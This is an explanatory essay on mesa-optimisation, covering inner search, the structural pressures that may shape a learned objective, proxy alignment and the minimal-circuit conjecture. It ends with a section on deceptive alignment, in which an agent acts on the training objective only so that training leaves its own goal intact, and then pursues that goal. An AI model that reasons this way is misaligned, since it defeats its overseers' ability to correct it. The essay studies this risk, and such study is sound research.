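# Learned optimisation and the structural pressures that may form internal goals

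## What learned optimisation is and what can push on it

Learned optimisation, or mesa-optimisation, occurs when training produces a network that itself optimises, meaning it searches among possible answers or actions for those that do well on some criterion. Programmers choose the criterion used to score the network during training but not the one the network uses in its own search, and the two need not match. AI safety researchers therefore want to know what makes this inner search likely and what determines its criterion.

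A neural network is in effect a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input (a picture, a sentence, the state of a game) into an output. Instead of setting the parameters by hand, programmers choose a measure of performance, either a loss to minimise or a reward to maximise, and a learning algorithm, usually gradient descent. The algorithm changes the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that improves the score on the training data. The score depends almost entirely on outputs. Two networks that give the same outputs on every training example get the same score, even if they compute those outputs in different ways.

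The usual vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They call a system an optimiser if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function that it explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches among parameter settings, as does a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves. When gradient descent produces a network that is also an optimiser, the learning algorithm is called the base optimiser and the network the mesa-optimiser. The base objective is the loss or reward by which the learning algorithm selects among networks, and the mesa-objective is the criterion by which the network selects among its own possible outputs.

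"Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimiser sits one level above the learning algorithm and tunes it, while a mesa-optimiser sits one level below. Hubinger and colleagues make clear that the term describes the algorithm the whole network runs, not a small agent somewhere inside it. Their example is TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent (one that learns to act from reward) whose designers built in a search over a tree of predicted future states. A flexible enough network might learn a similar procedure without anyone building it in. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the idea is not limited to agents that act for reward and can apply to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that learns to predict the next word of a text.

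If one assumes, for simplicity, that the mesa-optimiser always finds the best policy by its own criterion, two nested maximisations capture the relation between the levels:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

θ stands for the parameters, π_θ for the policy (the rule from situations to actions) that a network with those parameters follows, and E for an average. The mesa-objective, O_mesa, appears only in the second line. The base optimiser picks θ by how well the resulting policy scores on the base objective, so the mesa-objective affects the choice only through the policy. After training stops, the base objective has no further effect on the network's output.

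### Bottle caps and red doors

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. The optimiser was the person who searched through possible shapes for one that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. They think image classifiers are generally like the cap, because training has tuned them for low error but they do no optimising of their own.

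The example comes from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, and he credits it largely to Abram Demski. Filan was arguing against a definition by results, under which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity would be much lower if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap meets this definition, which seems wrong. He concedes that the cap is a weak counterexample, because "rigid object of a certain shape" describes it more simply than "optimiser" does, so he offers his liver as a second one. Without his liver he would earn nothing, and it is hard to imagine anything it could do that would raise his bank balance much further. It would still be odd to say the liver optimises his bank balance.

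The 2019 paper's third term, the behavioural objective, is the objective an observer would infer from a system's behaviour alone. Formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for working back from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Everything has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, whose objective is trivially to behave like a bottle cap. Being able to assign an objective to a system therefore does not show that the system contains one.

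The same paper gives a toy example of the other half of the problem, where the system may well have an objective but we don't know which one. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red, earning a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would earn identical rewards in these mazes, so we can't tell them apart by their training scores. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, go just as skilfully to a red object, or get lost. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser pseudo-aligned when its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not beyond it.

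Hubinger said on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that if the two agents behave identically in training, the inductive biases of the training process must determine which one it produces. These biases are its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The maze is weaker evidence of search than it may seem, because an agent with a fixed habit of heading towards red would end up in the same place as one that planned a route there.

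### Daemons and evolution

The worry predates its present name. *Mesa-Optimization*, an Alignment Forum encyclopaedia entry by Rice, Bensinger and Bloom, cites a similar idea in a message that Wei Dai posted to an online discussion in December 2003, and records two earlier labels, "inner optimizers" and "optimization daemons". Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an article from about 2016, gave the second its fullest treatment, describing how heavy optimisation pressure on a system can "crystallize" it into an optimiser. The standard example was natural selection, which shaped DNA for replication until the DNA specified brains with goals of their own. In that terminology, humans are daemons of natural selection. Hubinger and colleagues set out to replace the word "daemon", partly because its origin in talk about humans had given it anthropomorphic overtones.

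They still kept the analogy with evolution. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of an organism and its relatives in passing on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, carry out heuristics that evolution has already selected. Humans also plan, and can do things that are quite new in evolutionary history, such as building computers. Few humans place explicit value on how common their genes become, and some decide to have no children. In this analogy, evolution is the base optimiser, brains are mesa-optimisers, and their objectives differ.

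The 2019 paper offers the analogy with evolution as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof, and says in a footnote that its authors do not expect the analogy "to live up to intense scrutiny". That seems right. The analogy shows that a process which selects on results can produce planners with other goals, but it leaves open how often gradient descent does so. The two processes also differ, since evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, whereas gradient descent sets each parameter directly. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a picture of the brain, due to the researcher Steve Byrnes, that suggests a different mapping. In this picture, one part of the brain learns from experience over a lifetime, and another part, mostly hardwired, supplies the goals and reward signals that steer the learning. If Byrnes is right, the part that learns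 is the closer counterpart of a trained network, and evolution looks more like the engineer who wrote the reward.

### How strictly to take "objective"

Researchers have no agreed, precise definition of an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues noted this in 2019 and added that, because so little of a network's workings could be seen, it would be hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimiser. Filan, reviewing his own post later, still knew of no definition that would let someone tell whether a system is an optimiser by inspecting its mechanism. In practice, people use the word "objective" in two ways. On the strict reading, a system has an objective only if it explicitly represents a criterion and runs a search that uses it. On the loose reading, a system has an objective if treating it as though it had one is a good way to predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls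 this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance.

On AXRP, Hubinger defends the strict reading on practical grounds. Inductive biases act on a network's internals, so estimating how likely training is to produce an optimiser requires knowing what an optimiser looks like inside, and in particular how simple it is. A behavioural definition does not provide this information. Behaviour in training also cannot distinguish a network that searches from one that has a large stock of heuristics and no objective, and the two may act very differently in new situations.

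The main objection to the strict reading is that it may exclude humans, who were supposed to be the prime example. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, a forum post, argues that most of what people do, such as walking, looking for food and talking, involves no explicit scoring of options. The post suggests that when a brain does decide, it compares three or four alternatives at most, after heuristics have ruled out most of the options. It also describes a simple network that learns a game of chests and keys, in which going to the nearest key is a good stand-in for earning the reward. The network could follow a wall until a key comes into view and then step towards it. It would be applying a rule of thumb, though an onlooker would naturally take it for a planner that values keys. It could still do the wrong thing competently in a new environment.

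One commenter replied that a system need not search all the time for its search to matter. A prisoner who plans an escape for an hour a day and otherwise behaves like everyone else is nearly as great a security problem as one who thinks of nothing but escape. Another commenter, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimisers, but would keep the claim that their own goals are in general distinct from the reward, whatever the right description of agents turns out to be.

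Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other. We might show that a network searches without knowing its criterion, or find that it behaves as though it had a goal but does not search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search produces coherent objectives, but admit that they do not know whether it is necessary or sufficient for them. Some later machine-learning papers use "mesa" in a sense that has little to do with goals. Von Oswald and colleagues, whose papers *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) lists, use it for networks that fit a small model to their input as they run. That is optimisation on almost anyone's definition, but its criterion is a good fit to that input, and it implies no plan for the outside world.

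### Structural pressure

Structural pressure here means anything other than the content of the reward or loss that favours one internal organisation of a network over another. For example, the maze agent's designers can keep its reward fixed at 1 for reaching a door and still choose whether to train it on one maze or a million, whether to give it a large or small network, and whether to give it memory. They can also train fifty such agents and keep only those that pass some further test. Any of these choices may change what the agent is like inside without changing what earns reward.

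Some of the pressure comes from the task distribution, the range of situations that training presents. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so search would add nothing. Chess has far too many positions for simple rules to be enough, and the strongest programs of 2019 searched as they played. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect varied tasks to favour internal search. They also suspect that the presence of people matters, because people plan and a network that has to predict them may develop planning machinery that it can also use itself.

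Other pressures come from the architecture and the learning algorithm. A model that stores a separate answer for every input will never be a mesa-optimiser, whatever its reward, but a small network has no room to store every answer. Gradient descent advances by small improvements, so it can reach a search procedure only if unfinished versions of that procedure already help. Memory lets a network compute for longer. The training method can also have biases, such as simplicity bias, which favours solutions with a short description, and time penalties, which count against solutions that need a lot of computation when they run. The 2019 paper conjectures that simplicity bias favours internal search and time penalties discourage it.

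The remaining pressure is selection among whole systems. Developers compare finished systems, release some and drop the rest, and customers keep using what works for them. This is closer to natural selection than gradient descent is, because it acts on whole systems and does not adjust their parameters. *Principal agent geometry and the emergence of mesa*, another forum post, applies a similar logic inside the network. In its account, internal routines that happen to correlate with reward become entrenched and so gain influence, much as a department that scores well on a poor metric may grow within a firm. The post offers this as a general account of where mesa-optimisers come from, but the analogy with firms, like the one with evolution, cannot show how often this happens.

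The term "structural pressure" covers factors that Hubinger and colleagues list separately. They sort the conditions for mesa-optimisation under two headings, the task and the base optimiser, and have no heading for selection among finished systems. They also count the base objective as part of the task, whereas the definition of structural pressure excludes it. The single name can wrongly suggest one force when there are several, some of them opposed. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, calls mesa-optimisation a structural problem and describes three "converging pressures" that make it likely in capable systems. The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues more cautiously described the conditions that lead learning algorithms to find mesa-optimisers as very poorly understood.

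### Three questions and four views

Hubinger and colleagues organised their paper around two questions: under what circumstances does training produce an optimiser, and what objective does that optimiser have? Structural pressure raises a third, which is whether the constraints under which a system learned or survived could give it an objective that no reward favoured. The red-seeking agent is not an example, since going to red things earned full reward throughout its training.

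*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) calls the question of whether general intelligence needs goals of its own making one of the most contested in the field. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves related results called selection theorems, which derive facts about an agent's internals from a guarantee about its performance. If an agent's average regret (its shortfall from the best achievable score) is low enough across suitably structured tasks, it must have certain kinds of memory and an internal state that supports prediction. Having these is not the same as having a goal, so showing that capable agents must have goals would require a separate argument.

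Answers to the three questions fall into four broad views. The first is that training will tend to produce internal search, because search is the most efficient way to perform well on varied tasks with limited capacity. The second mainly concerns which objective is learned. It holds that when several objectives earn the same reward, the structure of the task, the network and the learning algorithm determines which one the system learns. Sceptics of both views hold that training builds up many local dispositions, each tied to the kind of situation that reinforced it, with no single goal governing them all. The fourth view claims the most for structure. It holds that competence and the selection of systems that last necessarily produce goals, whether or not any reward favoured them.

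## The case that varied tasks and limited size produce internal search

A chess player can memorise good replies before a game or work them out at the board. Similarly, gradient descent can find good actions during training and leave the network with rules to apply, or it can produce a network that does some of the search itself each time it runs. The view that training tends to produce internal search rests on an argument about when the second option takes fewer resources.

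### The 2019 model

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Narrowing 1,024 possible policies to one takes ten bits. They hypothesise that guaranteeing any given level of performance requires a minimum number of bits, because after too few halvings the remaining policies will still include bad ones. These bits can come from training or from the network's own search.

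The measure is less clear for gradient descent, which doesn't halve anything. When Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues published the argument as a forum post, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, one reader suggested measuring how rare the result is. If only one parameter setting in 1,024 would reach a loss as low as the trained network's, training has applied ten bits of optimisation.

Now suppose that an environment consists of N instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimiser has P bits to spend, a quantity roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Building a search worth x bits into the network costs f(x) of them. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning the network's behaviour directly, and since tuning for one instance is no help with another, each instance gets only a share of (P − f(x))/N. The inner search needs no such division, because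 the network can turn all of it on whichever instance it meets. The total for each instance is therefore (P − f(x))/N + x, and the model assumes that training settles on the amount of search that makes this total largest:

x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x], subject to f(x) ≤ P

If f is smooth, this means adding search until the next bit of it would take N bits to build. Giving every instance one more bit of tuning also takes N bits, so up to that point search is the better use of them. As N grows, the tuning term shrinks towards zero, leaving only x.

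The 2019 paper leaves f unspecified, so these numbers are illustrative. Let P = 1000, f(0) = 0, and f(x) = 400 + x² for x above 0. Without search, each instance gets 1000/N bits. With search, each gets (600 − x²)/N + x, which peaks at x = N/2 unless the budget runs out first, at x² = 600, or about 24.5 bits of search.

| Instances (N) | Bits per instance without search | Bits per instance with the best search | Size of that search (x) |
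|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 62.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 50 | 35 | 10 |
| 40 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| 60 | 16.7 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

Inner search gives no advantage when N is below 40. Substituting x = N/2 into the formula gives 600/N + N/4, which exceeds 1000/N only if N/4 is greater than 400/N, so N² must be greater than 1,600.

The threshold comes entirely from the fixed 400 bits that any amount of search requires. If f(x) were just x², the best total would be 1000/N + N/4, which exceeds 1000/N for every N. Half a bit of search would be worthwhile even for a single instance, and the best amount would grow smoothly with N. With the fixed requirement, the best x jumps from 0 to 20 as N passes 40. More training doesn't move the threshold in this example, because the extra bits can also go into tuning. It is still 40 when P = 100,000. Too little training raises it, to 50 when P =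 500. If real training has a fixed requirement of this kind, gradually widening the tasks could make internal search worthwhile quite suddenly.

The model does not specify what the inner search looks for. For example, in mazes where every door is red, a search for doors and a search for red things supply the same number of useful bits.

### Pressures from the task

Search can also be useful when the training task never varies. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a network on one long maze, where it must output a route from start to finish. Storing a route with 10,000 left-or-right turns takes 10,000 bits. A general path-finding procedure reads the layout from the input, so it takes a few lines of code however long the maze is. In this sense, a mesa-optimiser is a compressed version of the policy it ends up following. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce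 a network that can solve any maze even though it only ever saw one.

Compression requires regularities. Chess, Go and shogi have an enormous number of positions, but one way of playing (tree search guided by rules of thumb) does well in all three games. Random noise has no such regularities, so a classifier trained on it can do little except memorise. The same reasoning suggests that developers who want to avoid internal search could train many narrow systems, each on a restricted task, that together do the work of one general system.

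The presence of people in the task is a more doubtful influence, because machinery for predicting planners may not help a system plan. One reader of the forum post tested the inference by replacing "optimisation" with other words. Being able to reason about photosynthesis doesn't enable a system to photosynthesise, and a system that reasons about arithmetic may need different machinery to do sums. Another participant distinguished a network that models people as a source of information from one that becomes a reasoner with human-like motives because that is a good way to reproduce what people write or decide. This participant thought the argument was speculative, and most plausible for distinctly human tasks such as judging criminal cases or writing fiction. A third pointed out that the argument doesn't depend on people, since any environment with several competing systems rewards a system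 for modelling the others.

### Pressures from the network and the learning algorithm

Gradient descent may not find a search procedure even when search is the best solution to a task, because the partial versions must also improve performance. A partial planner that can list moves but not compare them may do no better than no planner. *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) contrasts gradient descent with an ideal learner that would enumerate every model consistent with the data and pick the best. Gradient descent instead ends in a single local minimum, a parameter setting that no small change improves, and never examines the alternatives elsewhere.

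Reachability therefore counts against search. How much depends on how easily training escapes local minima and on whether a little search is already useful. Looking one move ahead is probably useful, so gradient descent could start there. Training has apparently produced search at least once, in a network that learned to plan in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban without a built-in planner.

A larger network, or one whose design allows a wider range of computations, can represent more algorithms, including search. But a larger network also has more room for stored answers and special-purpose rules. Search therefore seems most likely to emerge in a network with enough room for a search procedure but too little for these alternatives. One sceptical reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* suspected that if a network did learn something like tree search, a larger version trained in the same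 way would stop using it.

Simplicity bias favours compressed policies, and so perhaps search, even when the network has more capacity than it needs. Programmers can add this bias deliberately by penalising large parameters or by making parts of the network share them. It also arises without these measures, because neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data.

A time penalty works against search, because storing results during training saves computation when the network runs. *training trace priors and speed priors* describes the extreme case, in which a pressure for speed leads to circuits that hold the results of costly calculations in a lookup table, with an entry for every case met in training. (Time penalties may also affect which goal a network learns, which is a separate matter.)

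Memory relieves this pressure by letting a network save intermediate results and return to them. Recurrent networks do this in a simple way by passing their internal state from one step to the next. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues regarded a network that also kept its state between episodes as completely hypothetical.

DNA is far too short to list every connection in a brain, so evolution could only specify brains in compressed form. Hubinger and colleagues call this constraint an information funnel, and it may have added to the pressure towards search. Gradient descent normally has no information funnel, so the evolution of human planners is weaker evidence about neural networks than it first seems. A funnel could arise if an outer training process had to learn one compact recipe for designing many networks.

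Programmers can also write the search themselves and leave the network to learn only the objective. The network then gains less from learning its own search. One participant in the forum discussion also saw a benefit in knowing where the learned objective is, because programmers can then try to train it directly. In a network that has learned its own search, they may not know which parameters represent the objective.

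### The minimal-circuit conjecture

Hubinger and colleagues took the argument about time penalties to its limit and conjectured that the smallest or shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a given problem cannot be a mesa-optimiser. They called this conjecture speculative. A Boolean circuit is an arrangement of logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates in the longest chain between input and output.

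The conjecture grew out of a narrower question from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in *Open question* (2018). He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon that performs well only because doing so serves its own goals. He suspected not, because such a daemon must at some point work out that it should perform well, and a smaller circuit could leave out that step. This looked hard to prove because the daemon's calculations might be so scrambled, as if by encryption, that no efficient method could extract the smaller circuit from them.

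Hubinger gave a conditional answer the following year in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* The argument assumes a set of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit able to do them all contains a learning algorithm. Each task might be to classify a picture using some labelled examples. The argument also assumes that on one of these tasks the circuit learns a deceptive model, meaning one that does well in training and then fails in a harmful way. Hubinger then combines the tasks into a single large task that begins by drawing one of them at random. The smallest circuit for the large task is the same learning circuit, so on some inputs it will run the deceptive model. This can happen because the fastest method of finding a model does not generally find the model that runs fastest. *Musings on the Speed Prior* later explained that a quick search over algorithms will favour those that are easy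 to reach, which are likely to be simple.

The argument depends almost entirely on its premises. One commenter noticed that the formal proof uses no property of deception and would work for any other property. Another asked why the smallest circuit would contain a learning algorithm, since whatever removes unnecessary reasoning about deception should also remove the search and leave its result. Hubinger replied that stored results take up more space with every added problem, whereas the resources a learning algorithm needs per problem stay constant, so with enough problems the learning algorithm must be smaller. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to imagine a table beating gradient descent. The commenter agreed about the table but expected very good heuristics to beat both.

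Some standard facts about circuits support Hubinger's argument. A circuit can reproduce T steps of ordinary computation with roughly T² gates or fewer, whereas a complete table of answers grows exponentially with the length of the input. If a search finishes reasonably quickly, a circuit that runs it may well be smaller than one that stores every answer.

Later writers disagreed about the result. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* accepts that, with enough task variety and large enough models, biases towards simplicity and towards speed both select for networks that learn internally. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* expresses some doubt about the proof, and treats the number of steps a program runs, the number of gates in a circuit and the circuit's depth as separate biases. The 2019 conjecture remains unproved, and its broad form looks doubtful. The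 broad form fails if even one minimal circuit contains a learning algorithm, because learning is already optimisation, whereas Christiano's version fails only if the circuit's learning sometimes goes wrong. Christiano thought the question mattered little in itself, because almost all realistic training includes a strong bias towards simplicity.

### Testing the assumptions

The toy model gives each instance its own policy, but real tasks overlap. If 100 instances fall into 20 families and one policy serves each family, training has only 20 policies to tune, and search would not be worthwhile in the worked example. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* made this point with GPT-2, an early language model that handled many different tasks by predicting text in the same way. The reader suggested that work done in training may become more worthwhile as tasks multiply, because so much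 of it carries over. Hubinger and colleagues had acknowledged that N is vague, since environments can share broad features and differ in detail. Their argument still holds if the instances keep differing at some level. For instance, chess positions share rules and familiar patterns but often call for different moves.

A second weak point is the assumption that f doesn't depend on N. The paper defends it by arguing that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment. One reader thought this plainly false, because efficient search nearly always uses knowledge of its domain. For example, finding the longest path through a network of points is hard in general, but easy if every link has a direction and no route leads back to its start. The authors conceded that f varies, but replied that environments differ more in how much optimisation they demand than in how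 hard an optimiser is to build.

The result of the worked example depends heavily on this reply. If building a search that can handle all N instances takes 10N bits instead of a fixed 400, search beats plain tuning only between N = 40 and about N = 86. Above that, building the search uses so much of the bit budget that plain tuning does better again. More variety keeps favouring search only if the number of bits needed for a general search grows slowly with N.

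John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, points to general-purpose ways of producing heuristics as a reason to think a network might learn internal search. In a maze, for example, a solver can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit to help choose which corridor to try first. Dropping a constraint and solving the easier problem works in many other domains too. Search is also recursive, in that a procedure for getting from one city to another can find the route to a town in between, so a network that learns one such procedure can reuse it.

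Heuristics may still be good enough on their own. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi, combines a neural network with a tree search written by its programmers. Hubinger and colleagues took its success as a sign that such games require search. A reader answered that the network would play very well without the tree search and would probably improve if it were larger. The response was that the network alone would play at about International Master level, which is strong but not superhuman, and that it might be doing some search internally. The reader also noted that AlphaZero has a perfect simulator, the rules of the game. A network that has to learn the consequences of its actions may get them wrong, and a search based on wrong predictions may not generalise well.

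Someone else in the discussion invented a game in which heuristics seem useless. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string of characters. After each turn, a scrambling function called SHA-256 replaces the string with one that has no visible relation to it, and after ten turns the first bit of the result decides the winner. With no pattern to learn, a player has to try out continuations or memorise the outcomes. The sceptic accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but couldn't say which tasks those are. The argument from varied tasks is therefore reasonable but modest. Some tasks do require search, and it is an empirical question how many of the tasks developers care about are of this kind.

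Ivan Vendrov objected to the compression argument itself in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. The shortest program is often a search, but it may be a very slow one, such as a program that sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. Gradient descent adjusts a computation of fixed size rather than minimising program length. That computation has perhaps 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Any computation used to generate and compare candidates can't be used to run a better policy directly.

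Defenders of the compression argument reply that gradient descent favours short descriptions indirectly. A simple behaviour leaves many parameters free to vary, so more parameter settings produce it, and training is more likely to end in one of them. The discussion under Vendrov's post includes a counterexample in which the model is a single square matrix. Each simple behaviour, which discards information, has more settings than any one complicated behaviour, but there are so many complicated behaviours that a random matrix almost certainly has one of them. The reply therefore needs further assumptions about real networks, and it isn't obvious that they hold.

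Vendrov allows an exception for domains with few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes, where even a modest simplicity bias might favour search. He also uses "search" only for processes that evaluate many candidates before returning the best. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski calls these selection processes and contrasts them with control processes such as a thermostat, which acts on the gap between the current and desired temperatures without comparing alternatives. The 2019 definition covers only selection, so a network could contain a lot of sophisticated control and still not meet it.

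Wentworth uses "search" more broadly, to mean any procedure that takes a problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it. People planning a difficult project spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies and compare few complete plans. Vendrov's point about wasted computation is much weaker against this kind of search. But a procedure that accepts any goal has no particular goal until something supplies one, so this version of the argument makes internal search more plausible but gives less support to a fixed mesa-objective.

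### What language models change

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues noted that developers used vastly more computation to train a typical model than to run it, and they took this as a reason for training to do most of the optimising. Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before they answer. Each piece of text the model writes becomes part of its next input, so the text serves as memory, and a limit of 50 sequential steps applies to each piece rather than to the whole answer. A model can propose an approach, check it, abandon it and try another. In the toy model's terms, the ceiling on x has risen and the implicit time penalty has weakened. Vendrov's objection assumed a small fixed budget, so it is much weaker for these systems.

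Training is also far more varied than in the 2019 examples. One model may learn from fiction, court judgments, computer code and mathematical proofs. That makes N very large on a simple count, and it extends the argument about modelling people to most of the training data. However, the tasks share a lot of structure, so the number of distinct policies is unknown. In experiments, small networks shift from memorising to general learning as the number of training tasks grows, though general learning need not involve search among actions.

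Written reasoning also makes it harder to say where the criterion comes from. A model that compares three possible proofs in writing is searching by most definitions, at least if its text counts as part of the system. But the person who asked for the proof supplied the goal, and can replace it by asking for something else. Better answers from longer reasoning are therefore good evidence that search helps, but much weaker evidence of a mesa-objective that persists from one request to the next.

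## The case that structure picks the goal when reward cannot

If training produces a network that searches for good actions, the reward may still do little to determine which objective guides the search, because training scores only the resulting policy. Two mesa-objectives that lead to the same policy on the training data earn the same score, however long training continues on that data. If the network ends up with one and not the other, something besides the reward caused that, possibly the structure of the task, the network or the learning algorithm, or chance.

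### Buttons, lamps and cleaning robots

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a setting where pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns the lamp on. The reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight will both press the button as often as they can, so they earn the same reward.

Reward arrives ten seconds after each press, so a person reading the training data could work out that it comes from the lamp. But training scores the agent's actions, and both agents take the same ones. Extra information in the data therefore helps only if it changes which actions score well.

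Programmers can partly avoid this problem by writing the search procedure themselves and training a separate part of the system to predict reward. If the predictor expected reward at the moment of the press, its prediction would be ten seconds early every time, and training would correct it even though the agent was behaving well. The predictor could still be wrong in situations unlike those in training.

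Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three ways a mesa-optimiser can do well in training with the wrong objective: proxy, approximate and suboptimality alignment. In proxy alignment, the mesa-objective is correlated with the base objective during training. For example, a cleaning robot might maximise the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. Sweeping cleans the floor, so the robot scores well until it gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. Another robot might maximise the dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to collect dust is to clean the floor, but later the robot may find a potted plant and vacuum up the soil instead.

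In approximate alignment, the network pursues a distorted version of the base objective because it can't represent the exact one, so a larger network would reduce the error. In suboptimality alignment, the good behaviour depends on a mistake. A robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence might clean well because it wrongly predicts that vacuuming destroys dirt. If the robot becomes more capable and its predictions improve, it stops cleaning.

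### Why training might favour proxies

Part of the argument for proxies is that they save computation. A network pursuing a distant objective has to work out which actions promote it, and training can do that work in advance by giving the network an objective that is easier to pursue. Humans look for food and avoid pain without calculating the effect on their genes. A child who cared only about spreading genes would have to realise that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later. Such proxies need a fairly stable connection with the base objective, but the connection can be imperfect if the saving leaves more computation for planning.

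A time penalty discourages inner search, but if search arises anyway, the penalty makes a proxy objective more likely. Suppose a network can take 50 steps in sequence and needs 20 of them to infer which nearby outcomes serve the base objective. It has 30 left for planning, whereas a network that pursues a good proxy has all 50. Programmers who impose a time penalty to prevent mesa-optimisers may therefore make any that still appear less likely to have the intended objective.

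Proxies can also be shorter to describe. Many objectives fit the training data, and some are probably simpler than the intended one. How much simpler depends on what the network can learn from its input. Early humans had no sensory evidence of DNA, so a brain that cared about genes would have needed an inborn model of them, whereas food and pain correspond closely to sensory input. Language models read a lot of text that describes what people want, so an accurate objective may need fewer extra bits.

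The order in which a network learns its parts matters too. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter given the current values of the others, so a new component helps only if the components it relies on already work. The sweeping robot needs a model of how its movements affect dust. A robot that cares about cleanliness itself also needs a model relating dust to cleanliness, which is useless without the first model. Hubinger and colleagues infer that networks may become competent at pursuing proxies first and acquire the intended objective later, if at all. They call the argument informal, and it assumes that the network's computation divides neatly into such parts.

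These arguments suggest that the proxy will take little computation to pursue, be short to describe and be useful early in training, but many proxies fit that description. This is partly why researchers have turned to experiments in mazes and in CoinRun, a simple platform game.

### A head start of ten bits

A common way to make simplicity bias precise is to give each candidate objective a weight that halves with each additional bit in its description. Suppose the intended objective takes 100 bits to describe and a proxy takes 90. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and 2⁻⁹⁰, so the proxy starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the intended objective. If they were the only two candidates, the proxy would have a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

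Even a million training episodes don't change the ratio of the proxy's weight to the intended objective's if both objectives lead to the same actions, but one episode in which they lead to different actions can reverse it. If training accepts only networks with a perfect score, that episode eliminates the proxy. If training tolerates some errors and each such episode only halves the proxy's weight, ten episodes cancel an initial advantage of about 1,000 to 1.

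Programmers can try to supply these episodes through adversarial training, which means searching for situations where the network does the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this gets exponentially harder as the base objective gets longer. For an objective of 10 bits there are 1,023 shorter bit strings, and for one of 20 bits there are more than a million. But only some of these describe objectives that fit the earlier training data, and a single episode can eliminate many of them. If each episode eliminated half of the remaining candidates, 20 episodes would be enough for a million. It may be harder to think of situations that separate the intended objective from alternatives nobody has imagined.

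### Deceptive alignment

Adversarial training works only if the wrong objective leads to the wrong action. Hubinger and colleagues describe an extreme case where it doesn't, called deceptive alignment (later writers often call it scheming). A mesa-optimiser models the base objective and acts on it during training, but only as a means to a different objective of its own.

In one example, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible. The mesa-objective is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent after the first and second but not later. If the agent makes a wrong move in either of those two, training replaces its objective with the base objective, and it goes to A from then on.

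The example assumes that the agent knows all this. If it goes to B immediately, it reaches B in one episode out of five. If it goes to A twice and then to B three times, it reaches B in three of the five. An agent that maximises visits to B will therefore behave perfectly throughout training.

Hubinger and colleagues give three necessary conditions for deceptive alignment. The agent's objective must extend across parameter updates, since an agent that counts only the current episode goes straight to B. The agent must also have some model of the base objective and of the fact that training selects for it, or it has no reason to give up a visit now for more visits later. It must also expect the threat of modification to end, because otherwise it gains nothing by waiting.

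The condition that a system must model its training looks the easiest for an advanced system to meet. Small pieces of information about the base objective can each improve performance, so gradient descent could add them one at a time. A system might also learn about its situation from its input, as when a program that forecasts technology shares reads about how companies train AI. The expectation that modification will end doesn't have to be correct, but it is harder to learn by trial and error, so the agent would have to reach it by abstract reasoning or start with some tendency towards it.

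The need for a long-term objective is less certain to be met. The original example counts all episodes equally. If each episode counted only 65 per cent as much as the one before, the three later visits would together be worth about 0.88 times as much as one immediate visit, and going to B at once would be better. Waiting becomes the better choice above about 68 per cent.

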